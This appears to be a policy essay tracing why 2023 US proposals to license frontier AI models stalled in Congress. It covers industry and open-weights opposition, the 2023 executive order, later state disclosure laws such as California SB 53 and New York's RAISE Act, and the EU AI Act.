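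The newest proposal also relies on emergency powers. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. (It is unrelated to a Senate bill on fabricated exploitation, introduced in July, that has the same short name.) The House bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, according to Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government would have "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

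Critics say the draft would require permission to publish models, but its sponsors describe it differently. An emergency power would let developers release most models without asking, though for open weights it could become little different from a license. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check that work. If developers had to pass that check before release, and officials could use a bad result to invoke their emergency power, publishing weights would in effect require government approval.

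The three representatives released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They had not yet introduced it as a bill, and Beyer said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the representatives will almost certainly have to start in the next Congress.

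## Why none of the 2023 proposals became law

Congress never voted on any of the four licensing proposals because nobody turned one into a bill. OpenAI, Microsoft, and Anderljung and colleagues needed a sponsor in Congress, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were the obvious choices. In September 2023, Blumenthal said he aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*.

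The senators never introduced their licensing proposal as a bill, although the 118th Congress lasted until January 3, 2025, almost 16 months after they announced their framework. There are several plausible explanations, and dates help to test them, because some of the events that people blame happened after the proposals had already stalled.

### What did reach the Senate

One part of the framework got as far as the Senate floor. In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a short bill to stop AI companies from using Section 230 as a defense in court. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, according to *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, from Hawley's office. Since Cruz blocked a bill that dealt only with lawsuits, a bill creating an agency with the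 power to refuse licenses had no chance of passing by unanimous consent.

Licensing had little momentum by January 2024. That month Anna Lenhart, a former congressional staff member who tracked AI bills, wrote that approval before a product goes on the market was "currently missing from the dialogue in Congress" (Lenhart (2024), in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*). Yet three months earlier her tracker, at the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (2023), had listed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and its licensing body. She may have been thinking only of bills, but a specialist would probably have mentioned the framework if it had still been under active consideration.

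Romney and his colleagues introduced the closest thing to a licensing bill in that Congress two weeks before it ended. AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after its introduction.

Much milder bills failed too. One from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have had companies certify their own highest-risk systems, under Commerce Department oversight. The Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate on December 18, 2024 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024), and it expired about two weeks later. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, later said that seven of its AI bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. She thought Cruz hadn't been ready to negotiate (Lima-Strong, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing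 On AI Competitiveness*, 2025, transcript). Cruz told Axios (2024) that he saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach.

Most AI bills fail, regardless of their content. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those that became law, nearly half were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none gave an agency broad power to regulate AI.

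A licensing bill would therefore probably have failed even if the senators had written one. But senators often introduce bills that have no chance of passing, so this doesn't explain why they didn't write one, or why licensing never got as far as the milder bills did.

### Voluntary promises and the executive order

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, and to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights from theft. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best ones already available. They also let each company decide when to publish its weights, which suited Meta, since it had released Llama 2 three days earlier.

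The commitments included some of the conditions that a license would have imposed, but no official could block a release or punish a company for breaking its word. They clearly hadn't satisfied Blumenthal and Hawley, who announced their framework seven weeks later, and the White House said it would still pursue legislation. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, signed up on September 12, the day of the senators' hearing on the framework.

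President Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model's weights, and how the companies protected those weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Matheny had suggested for the same purpose in April.

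Biden probably could not have created a licensing system by executive order. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a strong regime for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". The order therefore focused on collecting information, which was roughly what a president could do alone, and left it to Congress to create any power to refuse a model a license.

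The executive order's reporting duty may also have given Congress a reason to wait, since a senator unsure about licensing could first see what the reports contained. This is an inference, and later evidence doesn't favor it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty, and Congress still did not pass a licensing law.

The order also required the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its report on July 30, 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and build the expertise to act if those signs appeared.

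The NTIA report was the closest the federal government came to deciding the question the 2023 proposals had left open. Under the NTIA's approach, officials would need evidence of a danger before restricting a release, whereas under a license the developer would have to satisfy officials before releasing the weights. The report came almost 11 months after the framework, so it can't be why Blumenthal missed his deadline. But it did make it harder to argue in late 2024 that the administration's own experts wanted limits on publishing weights.

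### The Senate leaders' other plan

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran a separate process. In the fall of 2023, he and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private "AI Insight Forums" where executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) described the forums as a way to build consensus outside the normal committee process, and contrasted them with Blumenthal and Hawley's work, which came out of ordinary hearings.

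The first forum was on September 13, the day after the senators' hearing on their framework. Zuckerberg, Altman and Elon Musk were among the guests. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand, without having to specify what kind of role. Hawley stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

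Open weights came up at the closed meeting. *The Washington Post* reported that Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, said his group had spent $800 to strip the safeguards from Llama 2, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such instructions on the internet. Their disagreement was about marginal risk, and a closed meeting was a poor place to settle it because outsiders could not check what the model had written.

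The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. Their most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. They also supported work on better safety tests and encouraged companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to investigate the differences between closed and open release, but did not propose a licensing agency. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the group had left most of the work of drafting a bill to the committees.

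Blumenthal and Hawley led a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, but a licensing bill in 2023 would probably have gone to the Commerce Committee, where the Senate sent both the Romney bill and their own 2025 bill. They would then have had to persuade Cantwell, who was advancing milder bills, and Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. Schumer also ran a separate process, and the roadmap did not mention licensing. It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that the framework lost its chance there.

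### Opposition from developers, investors and researchers

Some opponents of licensing were mainly concerned about open models. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found Google's AI research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that requiring licenses for AI "would crush innovation". He accused some large companies of stirring up fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open source. The accusation was hard to prove, since a company can sincerely worry about a danger and still profit from a rule against it.

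Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the leading open developer, defended open models before the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, a week after another committee's hearing on the framework. At the end of October, LeCun, Ng and Narayanan signed a statement organized by Mozilla. It acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but treated openness as a way to find and fix problems, and argued that keeping models closed was not the only way to prevent serious harm and could itself be dangerous.

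Even the executive order's reporting rule met resistance. In November, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* described many objections from industry and academia, and named Steven Sinofsky of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the critics. The critics argued that AI is a general-purpose tool like a hammer, and that it makes more sense to prosecute assault than to license hammers. They also complained that 10²⁶ operations was an arbitrary limit on progress, although the order only required a report. Andreessen Horowitz's founders then wrote to Biden, with LeCun and several startup executives, to warn that the order's definition of a covered model was too broad.

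People who reacted this strongly to a reporting duty would have fought a license much harder. The think tank R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had criticized the letter to Meta, described the framework in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) as "going much further" than Schumer's effort. Howard, Mostaque, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the detailed case against licensing or broad rules.

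The opposition was public and early enough to matter, but its effect on the senators is less certain. The letter to Meta shows that Blumenthal and Hawley had heard the case for open models by June 2023 and found much of it reasonable, but they still proposed a license.

### Missing tests and a missing agency

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief responding to Altman's testimony, warned that hurried proposals "may distract, fail, or backfire". In their view, a licensing system would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or test standards, which "would take months, if not years to establish", according to Stanford HAI's web version of the brief. They also feared that licensing could burden small developers and safety researchers while large companies gained market power. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues published the full analysis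 as a law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), in December 2024, when the 2023–24 Congress was ending.

Supporters of licensing, including Anderljung and colleagues, mostly agreed that the tests were immature. Lenhart noticed that nearly every bill she tracked depended on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards first. She called these standards "pre-requisites" for serious mandates and thought the agency lacked the resources to produce them.

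Defining when a developer needs a license would also have been difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions that lawmakers would have to answer if they based the requirement on training computation. They ask whether repeated work counts when a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and whether the computation used to generate artificial training data counts. Some models may eventually keep learning while people use them, and then nearly all the computation a company performs could count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a statute would need clear answers while the technology keeps changing, though they don't consider the questions unanswerable.

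OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 supports their point. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They would regulate large AI companies, identified by their spending on research or computing rather than by the properties of their models. Bank regulators license companies in a similar way. This approach would also exempt a small developer that publishes an unusually capable model, which could be an advantage or a serious gap.

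Technical immaturity was a good reason to hesitate, but Congress could have created the agency first and let it develop the tests, as the framework would have allowed. Guha and colleagues also applied many of their objections to registration, disclosure and audits, and several governments have since adopted those tools. The missing tests help explain why lawmakers preferred disclosure, but they don't show that licensing was impossible.

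### Altman and Smith in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing about competing with China. Cruz, who now chaired the committee, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI" would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Smith agreed that the country should be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements". Twenty months earlier, Smith had told Blumenthal that licensing was indispensable in some high-risk cases.

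Cruz had worded the question so that almost any executive would say yes. Altman's explanation was mostly about access to data, chips and infrastructure. He did not discuss a license limited to a few very capable models, but he made no exception for one either. When Senator Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

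Altman's written statement for the 2025 hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), does not mention licensing. In it he wrote, "We want to open source very capable models," which would have been surprising in 2023. OpenAI published gpt-oss three months later. In a Fortune report on the hearing, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, Goldman (2025) pointed out that safety had dominated Altman's first appearance and was almost absent from this one.

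This reversal came four months after the Congress of 2023 and 2024 had closed, so it cannot explain why nobody introduced a bill before then. News coverage nevertheless often treats it as the end of the licensing idea. OpenAI had shown some reluctance in August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. However, it objected to the state setting such rules and was still asking the federal government to do so.

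The reversal made licensing harder to revive, because a senator could no longer argue that the industry's best-known executive was asking for it. Schatz, a Democrat who favored some regulation, said at the hearing that he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing "European style preapproval". Blumenthal, also a Democrat, had proposed a license less than two years before, but he did not sit on the panel that day.

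### The 2024 election and competition with China

The 2024 election changed who controlled the Commerce Committee and what the White House wanted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that Trump promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's executive order, which the Republican platform called dangerous. In 2024 Cruz had proposed a ten-year ban on measures like that order to his committee, and according to Axios no other senator supported him. After January 2025 he decided which AI bills the committee would consider.

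Competition with China was the main argument for the new approach. At the May hearing, Cruz contrasted American "entrepreneurial freedom" with the "command and control policies of Europe" and said America had to win the AI race. Altman had also warned about competition with China in 2023, but thought licensing was worth the risk. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made the warning seem much more urgent.

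Neither explanation accounts for the first year. Democrats controlled the Senate throughout 2023 and 2024, the framework had a Republican co-sponsor, and R1 did not yet exist. Politics best explains why the milder bills failed at the end of 2024, a failure that Cantwell and Cruz both described in partisan terms, and why nobody seriously attempted licensing in 2025.

By 2026 the administration was controlling some releases without a licensing law. Trump's order of June 2 ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think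 tank, calls this de facto licensing, done in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress.

The description is fair in one respect, since OpenAI waited for officials before releasing the model widely. A license created by Congress would at least have had published conditions and probably a way to appeal. An administration that had promised deregulation asked for approval before release once a model's hacking abilities alarmed officials, which casts doubt on the idea that American politicians simply rejected such approval.

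Legislation may have more support in the Congress that takes office in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) reports an appetite for strict AI rules among members of that Congress but expects any bill to have to survive a presidential veto.

### Was the public opposed?

Nothing in the polls suggests that public opposition blocked the proposals. Both surveys that Anderljung and colleagues cited found majority support for approving some AI systems in advance. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of people who had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT were more worried that the government would regulate chatbots too little than too much. Three years later, the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* still described polls as showing that the public wanted more oversight.

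These answers are weaker evidence of support for licensing than they look. People can want more regulation without wanting a federal agency that can block a model, and the surveys did not ask them to weigh a license against cheaper AI, free downloads or competition with China. People also tell pollsters they support many things that don't affect how they vote. Broad but mild support probably put little pressure on senators, while the companies and researchers who objected had strong reasons to contact them.

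### What governments passed instead

The European Union and three American states did pass laws on frontier models. These laws rely on disclosure, notification and audits, but none requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model.

| Law | Signed | Distinctive requirement | Outside audit required? | Permission before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Notify the European Commission about models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not in the Act's own text | No |
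| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No, but developers must disclose whether they used one | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Report incidents within 72 hours; a state oversight office | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Have an auditor check compliance with the developer's own policies | Yes | No |

The European law is less strict about models than Cruz and Schatz implied. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once it reaches 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must test the model, reduce its risks and protect it. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, but the Commission can later require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

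The European law gives open models a limited exemption. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open license can skip some of the documentation required of others, but it must still have a copyright policy and summarize its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify, but DeepSeek-V3 could. The law is stricter with the largest open models, but it does not require any developer to apply for a license.

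The history of state legislation is the best available evidence of which requirements could become law. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, would have made developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down. Cruz told the 2025 hearing that the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law Newsom signed a year later kept the safety plans and dropped the shutdown requirement.

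CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules, finds that across the country the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. None of the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills includes a shutdown requirement. Lawmakers in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement from the final texts. If states could not agree to make companies hire an evaluator, a license that let officials refuse a model would have been much harder to pass.

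The penalties are modest too. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* puts the maximum fine at $1 million under the California law, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones under New York's. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may care more about the embarrassment of publishing a bad safety report than about the fine.

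AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure laws are the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments. Both can be right, since a disclosure law helps officials learn what companies are doing, but a company that honestly describes a poor safety plan may still comply with the law.

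Illinois went a little further, with auditors who check whether a developer follows its own policies but not whether those policies are strong enough. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Newsom proposed in November 2026 to give California minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. Mandatory standards would be a large step toward licensing, even if developers could still release a model without prior approval.

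### How much did open weights matter?

Concern for open weights contributed to the failure of licensing but probably was not decisive. The Thune–Klobuchar bill, which left developers free to publish their weights, also failed in the Senate, as did the Commerce Committee's other AI bills. Cruz's objections were about bureaucracy, Biden and Europe. Even if Blumenthal and Hawley had exempted every open model from their licensing requirement, they would still have faced Schumer's rival process, the lack of tests and a Commerce Committee that preferred a milder approach.

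The open-model argument had more visible effects elsewhere. It shaped the NTIA's recommendation to leave weights unrestricted for now, and it was prominent in the fight over SB 1047. The week the bill was introduced, Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Its sponsors later limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. This removed one of the main reasons an open developer could not have complied, but the bill still failed. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's threshold, not its treatment of open weights. He complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

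Leaving weights out of the framework may also have hurt its chances. Developers of open models had to guess whether the license would let them publish weights, and the senators' letter to Meta gave them reason to think it would not. An explicit path to open release, like the one Romney and his colleagues proposed seven months later, might have reduced their opposition. But by then, neither of the framework's sponsors was trying to pass a licensing bill.
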